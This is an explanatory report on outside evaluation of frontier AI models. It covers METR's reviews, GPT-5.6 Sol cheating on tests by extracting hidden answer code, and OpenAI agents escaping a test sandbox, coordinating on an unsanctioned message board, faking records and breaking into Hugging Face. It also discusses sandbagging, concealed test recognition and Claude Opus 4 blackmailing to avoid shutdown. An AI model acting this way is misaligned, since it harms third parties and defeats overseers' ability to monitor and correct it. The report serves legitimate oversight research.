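Two Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, also reviewed the pilot report, and the company published their review alongside METR's. The report's team largely agreed with both. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a direct comparison of insiders and outsiders. But both groups criticised a written argument rather than searching a model for flaws, and METR depended on Anthropic for its non-public evidence. Any difference between the reviews could come from differences in access or time rather than blind spots.

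Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR noticed some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment, its set of tests for unwanted goals and conduct, had not caught. METR took this as a sign that similar behaviour might remain undetected, and worried that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the results (METR, 2026). METR's summary does not establish whether another team at Anthropic, or a customer, had already seen the misbehaviour.

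METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore rested partly on evidence Anthropic didn't have when it released the model.

METR was harsher about one section of a separate document, Anthropic's general Risk Report of February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on an internal survey about how staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no",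 and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

Anthropic very probably didn't know about the miscounted answer, because it looks like a slip and Anthropic had nothing to gain from an error that any reviewer with the data could spot. The error is also tiny, though a single answer matters more in a small survey. The missing argument about faster research is more important, and it is hard to say whether Anthropic's staff never thought of it or chose to leave it out.

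METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field, supported the conclusion. Outside reviewers are well placed to point out when a developer's conclusion is right but poorly supported. Anthropic prepared changes to the public version in response to the review, but METR's second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

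### What four developers told METR

The *Frontier Risk Report* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For an assessment running from 16 February to 16 March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI development was progressing. METR ran its own benchmarks, set the models eight open-ended challenges, and collected incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

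METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it robust against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

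Much of this was previously undisclosed rather than newly discovered. Some of the incidents came from companies' private reports to METR, so somebody at each of those companies already knew about them. But each company's private incidents were hidden from the other three companies and the public. It is harder to tell whether the overall conclusion about rogue deployments was new, because the companies' own staff may have reached the same view without publishing it.

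METR also predicted that agents would become able to start much more robust rogue deployments in the following months. By the time it published the report in May 2026, agents at OpenAI had already begun passing messages to each other through an internal software service, which OpenAI had not intended. This began after the assessment period, so METR could not have included it.

### The test that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on

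Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to raw chains of thought. It also answered a questionnaire.

METR could not get a reliable measurement because the model cheated so much that the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

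| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not treat any of these as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this judgement on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in the field. This is fairly weak confirmation because OpenAI supplied part of the evidence.

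OpenAI already knew something about the cheating, since it had told METR about internal incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour, but it had not disclosed the tendency publicly. METR measured how often the model cheated on METR's own tasks and published its findings, and that rate may have been new to OpenAI.

METR called the way OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents a reassuring sign about the company's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment. It published that view on 26 June 2026. OpenAI later established that agents in a cybersecurity test first took over an internal OpenAI service that same day. METR can hardly be blamed for this, because OpenAI was running those tests inside its own systems, and METR had warned that testing a model before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring. But outside researchers can also be wrongly reassured,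 and none of the four kinds of finding covers dangers they missed.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was the first to announce it. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They escaped the isolated environment OpenAI had put them in and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how to pass. The table combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

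| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access against the rules. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and noticed the message board, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took it offline. |
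| 7 July | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. |
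| 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. |

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reconstructs the events from a conference talk. He, too, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, only to learn that Hugging Face had already done so.

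This is the best-documented case of an outsider knowing something before the developer did. According to OpenAI's own dates, it did not connect the attack with its agents until four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face needed no access to OpenAI's models to detect the intrusion. It had its own security records, software that flagged anomalies in them, and AI agents that helped it analyse more than 17,000 events.

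People who suffer harm can be good at detecting it, but they seldom see its cause. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI system had attacked it, but couldn't tell whose system it was. OpenAI had records that would identify the system, but didn't know there was any reason to check them. The companies identified it by sharing what they knew, which suggests that developers need an easy way to hear from victims as much as they need outside testers.

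Victims also detect harm only after it has happened, and Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. A small company without security staff might have taken weeks to notice, or never noticed. If a chatbot gave thousands of people slightly bad medical advice, nobody would see the pattern because each person would see only one disappointing outcome. Victims of a biological weapon would detect the harm far too late for it to be of use. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether researchers with access to a model would find such dangers earlier.

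It also complicates the argument that insiders fail because they can't see certain flaws, since OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs. The company concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of agents talking to each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed the signs and failed to act on them. An outsider with no stake in finishing the tests might have pressed harder to stop them in June, but only if someone had shown them the alert and given them a person to call.

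### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood to investigate how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood as the investigators. They spent about six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth.

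The inquiry's scope was narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records it reviewed came from the shorter period. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the company's planned repairs would help. The investigators also could not question the internal research model that made up about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR had estimated that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

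The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. A fault in the test had given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators think they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Roughly 7% of the agents' records contained actions the agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators saw were small tests.

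It is unclear which of these findings were new to OpenAI. Its staff were investigating the same events at the same time, and the company publicly described the message board during the inquiry. OpenAI says the outsiders' work informed its analysis but does not say which facts it learned from them. Nearly all the detail about the agents' reasoning was new to readers outside the company.

The outside investigators' best-documented contribution was showing that the evidence OpenAI had given them was incomplete. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and thought, and added about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. To see how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only 3 to a transcript in their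 set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then used a simpler, more inclusive search to assemble nearly 1,200 transcripts and invited the investigators back.

This time they could trace 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set, and 93 to the exact action. METR inferred that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't prove that, since a true share of about 95% could also produce this result, but the improvement was very large. The investigators learned only on this last visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their records. If they had accepted the original selection, they would have published a less complete and partly misleading account.

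The inquiry's method had a serious weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so three people could not read them. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR reports that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR saw no sign that they were lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

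The process also produced false alarms, most of which the investigators caught. They asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, but many of its claims did not hold up. Their software also flagged one case of tampering that seemed to predate the message board, but they now believe the flag was an error. Readers seldom learn of such false alarms because careful researchers remove them before publication. METR expects that some errors remain.

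OpenAI had shut down the research model before the investigators arrived, so they can't be credited with that decision. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as theirs, set out plans to improve security, monitoring, training and incident response. The investigators had no mandate to assess those plans and did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work doesn't confirm either the plans or the report.

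### Two tests from 2025

Two earlier cases involved older models and are more useful for showing what different outsiders notice than for judging today's systems. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. It also found some sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in every tested model from both companies except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, which made them less likely to invent facts but also less useful.

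Anthropic's tests confirmed a known problem with sycophancy in OpenAI's models. OpenAI had publicly withdrawn an update to GPT-4o for that reason in the spring. The extent of the models' willingness to help with harmful requests may have been new to OpenAI, but neither company published what it had already known about its own models. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had released by the time the results came out. It had been developing that model before the exchange, so the improvements are poor evidence that Anthropic's findings had an effect.

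Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, studied a pre-release version of o3 in April 2025. Its researchers talked to the model, then used automated agents to hold many more conversations and look for patterns. The model often claimed to have done things it could not have done, such as running computer code when it had no tool to do so, and when challenged it tended to invent more details to defend the claim. OpenAI's own tests had shown that o3 made more false statements about people than its predecessor did. It is unclear whether the company also knew that the model invented actions, so the finding could be new or previously undisclosed. In either case, the study is a good example of outsiders investigating a different question, because a test of factual knowledge would not reveal that a model makes false claims about its own work.

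### What the published record leaves out

These cases are not a random sample of outside research, because developers decide whom to admit and often what those people may publish, and researchers decide which results to write up. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that outsiders carry out 20 investigations and find a serious new flaw in 5 of them, or 25%. If developers allow publication of all 15 reports that found no serious flaw but only 1 of the 5 that did, about 6% of the published reports will describe a serious flaw. If researchers instead publish all 5 discoveries and only 5 of the other results, half of the published reports will describe one. Readers could not tell from the reports alone which kind of selection had occurred.

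METR's work shows both pressures. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information, although METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions. In the four-developer assessment, METR did not need approval for the final report, but any company could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to release its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and took care not to encourage comparisons between the companies. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in, and they admit that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions in each case.

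Some findings may also never reach the public, because arrangements such as SecureBio's with Anthropic require approval before publication. The embedding agreements of October and November 2026 give outsiders more access, but they won't solve this problem unless the outsiders can publish results the developer dislikes.

METR did most of the work described here, on its own or with Redwood, so the cases are much better evidence of what one skilled, well-connected organisation can find than of what outsiders in general can find. They barely test whether virologists, Bengali speakers or other people unlike the developer's staff would notice different flaws.

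A fairer test would give an inside team and an outside team the same version of a model, with equal access, time and computing power. Each team would list the model's flaws before seeing the other's list. Independent judges who did not know which team wrote which list would then decide which flaws were real and serious. The developer could also have a separate group plant some flaws in the model beforehand, so that the judges could tell if both teams missed any of them. None of the cases above worked this way, though the inside and outside reviews of Anthropic's pilot report came closest. The Hugging Face investigators had to spend much of their time finding out how much evidence they lacked.

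## How deep access has to go

How much access outsiders need depends on what they want to find out. A researcher studying whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice can learn a lot from an ordinary customer account, while METR and Redwood needed nearly 1,200 internal transcripts to work out what OpenAI's agents had been doing. Developers often describe access with a single phrase, such as "pre-deployment" or "employee-level", from which readers can learn little about what the evaluators could do. People can also disagree about whether a phrase fits, as they did over OpenAI's November pilot.

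### The model, information about it, and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model (model access), what the developer tells them about its training, testing and deployment (model information), and how much time they have to work. An evaluator could have a month with a model but know nothing about its training, or have extensive documentation but only three days to read it.

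More of one part of access can sometimes make up for less of another. An evaluator who is short of time can get a precise result from fewer trials if the developer reveals the probabilities behind the model's answers. But extra documents are of little use to an evaluator without time to read them, and some gaps can't be filled this way. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Evaluators who can see only the model's outputs would find a backdoor very hard to detect, even with the full training data.

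### What outputs can show

With black-box access, evaluators send the model inputs and read its outputs. They can get much more than a customer does. A developer can switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, offer versions saved at different points in training, or provide a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also show the raw chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues count all of these as black-box access because none exposes the calculations inside the model. METR had this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a guide to setting up OpenAI's own software for running the model as a coding agent.

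Researchers can use black-box access to learn how a model responds to requests and what it would do if its safeguards failed. Black-box access is much less useful for showing that a model never does something. Kaur calculated how little a clean test should change the estimated risk of a rare harm. Testers can reach the same conclusion with a confidence bound, which doesn't require them to choose the possible rates in advance.

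If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in ten million uses |
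|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or zero, but the trials alone can't show that. Three million trials may be practical when software can score one-line answers. If an expert had to spend a minute reading each answer, scoring them all would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

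Even these bounds are optimistic. If the 1,000 trials consist of 50 questions asked 20 times each, and the model always responds to a given question the same way, the testers have only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%. The bounds also hold only if the test questions resemble those the model will get in use, but somebody trying to cause harm will look for the inputs most likely to work. If only one six-digit code triggers a backdoor, testers who try 1,000 codes have a 0.1% chance of finding it, while anybody who knows the code will succeed every time.

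In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that outsiders often cannot audit a model rigorously with black-box access alone. As Charnock and colleagues summarise the argument, black-box methods had proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards), while access to the internals gave evaluators many more ways to search. Casper and colleagues wrote before models that reason at length in readable text became common. Raw chains of thought have since made black-box access more informative, but an evaluator still has to find an input that triggers the behaviour.

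### What the internals can show

Grey-box access exposes some of what happens inside the model, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. Suppose a model would start to answer a certain harmful request once in 10,000 attempts and refuse the rest. Evaluators who could only sample answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. If the harmful answer always began with the same word, evaluators with log-probabilities could read the probability of that word after one attempt. They would need fewer attempts to measure a rare response to a known prompt, but they would still have to work out which prompts to try.

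Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed, so it helps evaluators estimate how capable the model could become with a determined user. Charnock and colleagues think it is especially valuable when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

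White-box access lets evaluators examine all of the model's internals. They can read and change its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This helps with questions that can't be settled from its outputs, such as whether the model represents a situation as a test without mentioning it. Evaluators can also use gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would affect the output, to search for failures systematically instead of by trial and error.

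Che and colleagues tested some of these methods on open-weight models in 2025. Ordinary red-teamers change only the prompt, but this team also altered the model's weights or activations. Charnock and colleagues write that such attacks can uncover dangerous abilities that testing through inputs and outputs misses, and that red-teaming with access to the model's internal state gave more robust results than black-box queries alone.

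The three labels alone are not precise enough to describe an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues list some activations under grey-box access, while Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) treats access to activations as part of the white-box access that evaluators now need. A report that lists the tools its evaluators had will be much clearer than one that gives only a label.

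### Documents, training data and staff

An evaluator with every weight of a model could still misunderstand the risk it poses. Charnock and colleagues identify four kinds of non-public information that help:

- Training data helps to show what the model could have learned. An evaluator might ask how much material on dangerous viruses got past the developer's filters.
- Deployment settings show what the model can do in practice. The same model is riskier if its operators let it run code or search the internet.
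- Internal test results show whether the developer's findings agree with the evaluator's, and whether the developer tested the model with or without its safeguards.
- Details of safeguards show where they might fail, for example because a filter ignores text below a certain risk score.

A developer can disclose each of these in more or less detail. At minimum, it might only answer yes or no. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That could make METR a little more confident in its findings, but only if it trusted OpenAI, because it couldn't check the statement without seeing the results. Full test reports and transcripts would let an evaluator check whether the developer's tests were any good.

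Some dangers depend mainly on how a company uses a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore says auditors should have access to governance records, staff interviews and information about how the company allocates its computing power. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, white-box access to the models would not have revealed that on-call staff had seen the agents' message board and let the test continue. An outsider could have learned that from the alert log or by asking the staff.

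### Access levels and the European Code

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts of access into three levels. They match each level to a standard in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines "appropriate" methods as those suitable and necessary for their purpose, whether they use best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code does not mention these levels, so the matching is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation.

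| Level | Model access | Main information | Business days | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, raw chains of thought, versions saved during training and the option to turn filters off | Topics in the training data, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, brief statements about internal tests, description and performance of safeguards | At least 20 | Best practice |
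| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | All of AL1, plus detailed settings and a full description of internal test methods | At least 20 | State of the art |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus full access to activations, gradients and filters, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets | All of AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and internal rules on staff access | More than 20 | More innovative |

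Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the results. They think developers can already provide AL2. OpenAI had offered forms of fine-tuning and log-probabilities by 2023, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes details of their safeguards, including known vulnerabilities. But Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have disclosed more about training data than AL1 requires.

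The levels are useful as a shared vocabulary, but their descriptions don't quite match their contents. Charnock and colleagues call the information in AL1 "minimal", but it includes details of how the filters work, which they classify elsewhere as substantial disclosure. They also say evaluators at AL1 have too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, even though the table lists at least 20 business days for AL1, the same as for AL2.

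Sources also disagree about how much access the Code calls for. Under the Code, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), adequate access for external evaluators can include raw activations, gradients and log-probabilities. Apollo Research reads the same part of the Code as a standard for in-house evaluators. If the first reading is right, external evaluators may already be entitled to some of the access that Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and warn that following best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance.

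*Code of Practice for GPAI* adds to the uncertainty by defining best practice as the methods that providers of the most capable models accept as best for assessing and reducing risk. If those providers all give outsiders shallow access, they could argue that shallow access is best practice.

### A low score on a dangerous task

A hypothetical example shows how the levels differ in practice. Suppose a new model answers 100 multiple-choice questions about growing dangerous viruses, each with four options. It gets 26 right, about what it would get by guessing, while human experts get 60.

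A model may do poorly on an evaluation because it lacks the knowledge, because its safety training or filters stop it from answering properly, or because the evaluators used poor prompts. It may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. An evaluator with a customer account can't reliably tell these explanations apart.

At AL1, the evaluator can turn off the filters and switch to the helpful-only version. If the score rises to 55, refusal was the main cause of the low score, and the public's safety depends on how well the safeguards work. If it stays at 26, the evaluator should try better prompts, more reasoning time and useful tools before concluding that the model is incapable. The Code requires this kind of effort. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the requirement: developers must use methods that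 match the abilities of people who might misuse the model.

The evaluator can then read the chain of thought. If the model confuses basic facts about viruses, it probably lacks the knowledge. If it works out the right answer and then plans to give a wrong one, it is sandbagging. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading this reasoning, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS. IAPS warns that competition may push developers towards models that don't reason in human-readable text, which would make this check impossible.

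A chain of thought that shows no sign of deliberate underperformance is only weak evidence that there was none, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Sometimes the score is enough to detect it. A model that got only 5 of the 100 questions right would almost certainly have been avoiding the correct answers, since the chance of guessing that badly is less than one in a million. But a model that scored 26 could either not know the answers or be deliberately scoring close to chance.

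At AL2, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on a few dozen similar questions with correct answers, then test it on new ones. If the score jumps to 58, the model probably had the knowledge already, because a few dozen examples are unlikely to teach a specialist subject. The evaluator could give the same training to an older model known to lack the knowledge. If that model improved just as much, the examples would have been teaching the subject. If log-probabilities show that the correct option is nearly always the model's close second choice, that is also evidence that the score understates the model's knowledge.

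At AL3, the evaluator can look for signs in the activations that the model recognises the test, then suppress those signs and run the questions again. If the score rises from 26 to 50, recognising the test was probably lowering the score. The evaluator can also use a probe, a simple program trained to detect a particular pattern in the activations, such as one associated with deception.

Probes make mistakes too, and these matter when sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 1 in 20 low scores is due to sandbagging, and that a probe detects 90% of these cases but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other low scores. Then only about a third of its alarms will be correct. The evaluator should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to run more tests, which AL3 provides.

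### From open-weight models to closed ones

Most of the evidence that outsiders benefit from white-box access comes from open-weight models, because anyone can examine them without permission. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. The results may therefore not apply to models that developers keep on their own servers.

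Experiments on closed models suggest that black-box access is sometimes not enough, at least for studying how models behave when they recognise a test. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on o3 and edited the model's reasoning, which black-box evaluators normally can't do. When the researchers removed reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that o3 recognised would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

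Anthropic's staff suppressed internal signs of test recognition in two of their own models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Using probes and a tool that describes activations in words, they also found that Mythos Preview recognised tests without mentioning it in 6.5% of cases and mentioned it in only 0.8%. Evaluators who could only read the chain of thought would have missed most of the cases in which the model recognised a test. Anthropic later used another tool for translating activations into text and found signs of unspoken recognition 16% of the time. The results may not be directly comparable, and the tools' readings of activations are uncertain, so the exact rates are less reliable than the finding that reading the chain of thought is not enough.

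Results from open-weight models should carry over to closed models best when the question is what a model is capable of. Closed models are also neural networks with weights and activations, so evaluators can use the same methods on them, although the methods may work less well on larger models with different training. The results carry over less well when the question is what an ordinary user can get a model to do. A malicious user can retrain an open-weight model but can't change the weights of a closed one, and the closed model's developer can add filters and close accounts. If evaluators can bring out a dangerous ability only by altering a closed model's weights, they have learned how much harm the model could do if someone stole it or its safeguards failed, but not how likely either is.

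Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it. This rule would keep up with new methods better than a fixed list would. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from the rule, but the case for it is good, particularly since developers' own experiments supply much of the evidence that deeper access matters. The rule would not help when the developer had never examined the model's internals.

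Evaluators could have white-box access without being given the weights, by working through a controlled interface, on the developer's premises, or in a secure enclave like the one discussed in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### Twenty business days or four

The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025 the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week, and that Apollo Research and the UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They knew of no frontier developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

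The 2026 figures are mixed. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of the Code's figure. METR's assessment ran for four weeks, or about 20 business days, but that time was split across four developers. These are individual cases, and developers often don't publish the length of access, so they don't show whether evaluators generally have more time than they did in 2025.

Shortening an evaluation reduces testing time disproportionately, because some work, such as setup, takes the same time however long the evaluation lasts. Suppose evaluators need two days to get their software working with a new model and two days for each round of tests. They can complete one round in four days, but nine in 20 days, using what they learn in each round to design the next. With only one round, they will mostly run tests prepared for an earlier model and have no chance to investigate a surprising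 result.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, but Apollo Research was concerned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. An evaluator who suspects this needs time to design less recognisable tests or deeper access to suppress that recognition, and preferably both.

A longer evaluation may require the developer to delay a release and assign staff to help. The model may also change during the 20 days, so the evaluators could describe a version that nobody will use. Starting earlier would reduce the delay but leave more time for the model to change before release.

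Testing in a fixed period before release can also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research points out that a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment inside the company, or interfere with the training of its successor, long before the public can use it. For this reason, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It proposes starting with how developers monitor and restrict their internal agents, and with whether the models are aligned. Continuous assessment would solve the timing problem, but evaluators would still need blocks of uninterrupted time for difficult tests.

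### Whether access produces evidence

An obvious objection is that evaluators could have excellent access and still learn little. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states this objection in its title and raises the question of how to make sure the results are useful. The American think tank published it in September, after the main developers had promised to let evaluators into their operations.

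The objection has good grounds. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. She said results become more variable as evaluators move from a single model to a system built around it, and then to several agents working together. Embedded evaluators will study these more complex systems.

In July 2025, the UK AISI criticised many of the tests that researchers use to detect scheming. It found that they often relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and led to exaggerated conclusions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. One well-known experiment from that year left the main question open even though the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and had plenty of access. They gave models the emails of a fictional man who planned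 to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options until it chose blackmail, so the experiment showed that it could behave this way but not how often it would in ordinary use. The researchers defended the experiment as a way to identify real dangers and teach people about them, and it was suitable for that.

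The same test score can be valid evidence for one claim and not for another. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for Stanford HAI, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) define validity as how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a test score. They warn that companies test models on narrow tasks and then overstate what the results mean. In the virus example, 26 correct answers are good evidence that the model does badly on those questions under those conditions, but much weaker evidence that it could not help an amateur in a laboratory. White-box access could rule out sandbagging as the explanation for the score, but it wouldn't show how an amateur would use the model's advice.

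METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon had a similar problem, because the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. More access might have helped METR find out why the model cheated, but METR would still have had to decide whether to count a task as completed when the model cheated on it.

Access is necessary for some kinds of evidence, though it is never sufficient. Evaluators who can see only a model's outputs can't find out what it represents internally by designing better experiments, and they can't use statistics to recover records that a developer has withheld. The UK AISI's criticism also supports deeper access, because good controls may require evaluators to change one thing inside the model and keep everything else the same, as the o3 experiment did by editing the model's reasoning.

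Imperfect evidence can be useful if readers know how researchers produced it. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* argues that evaluations give policymakers less than ideal information, but that using it is far better than making policy without evidence. This holds, it argues, only if evaluators disclose who did the work, what they did, how they did it, and what the outputs were. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government article, similarly says evaluators should report enough for others to understand and trust the results. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that embedded evaluators should be open about the nature of their access.

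*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels that describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, whereas Charnock and colleagues' levels describe the access evaluators received. At the lowest assurance level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. An evaluation could therefore have AL3 access to a model and still offer little assurance about the company, if the evaluators ran poor tests or had to trust the company about everything else. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, current practice reaches the lowest assurance level at most, and the top two are not yet feasible.

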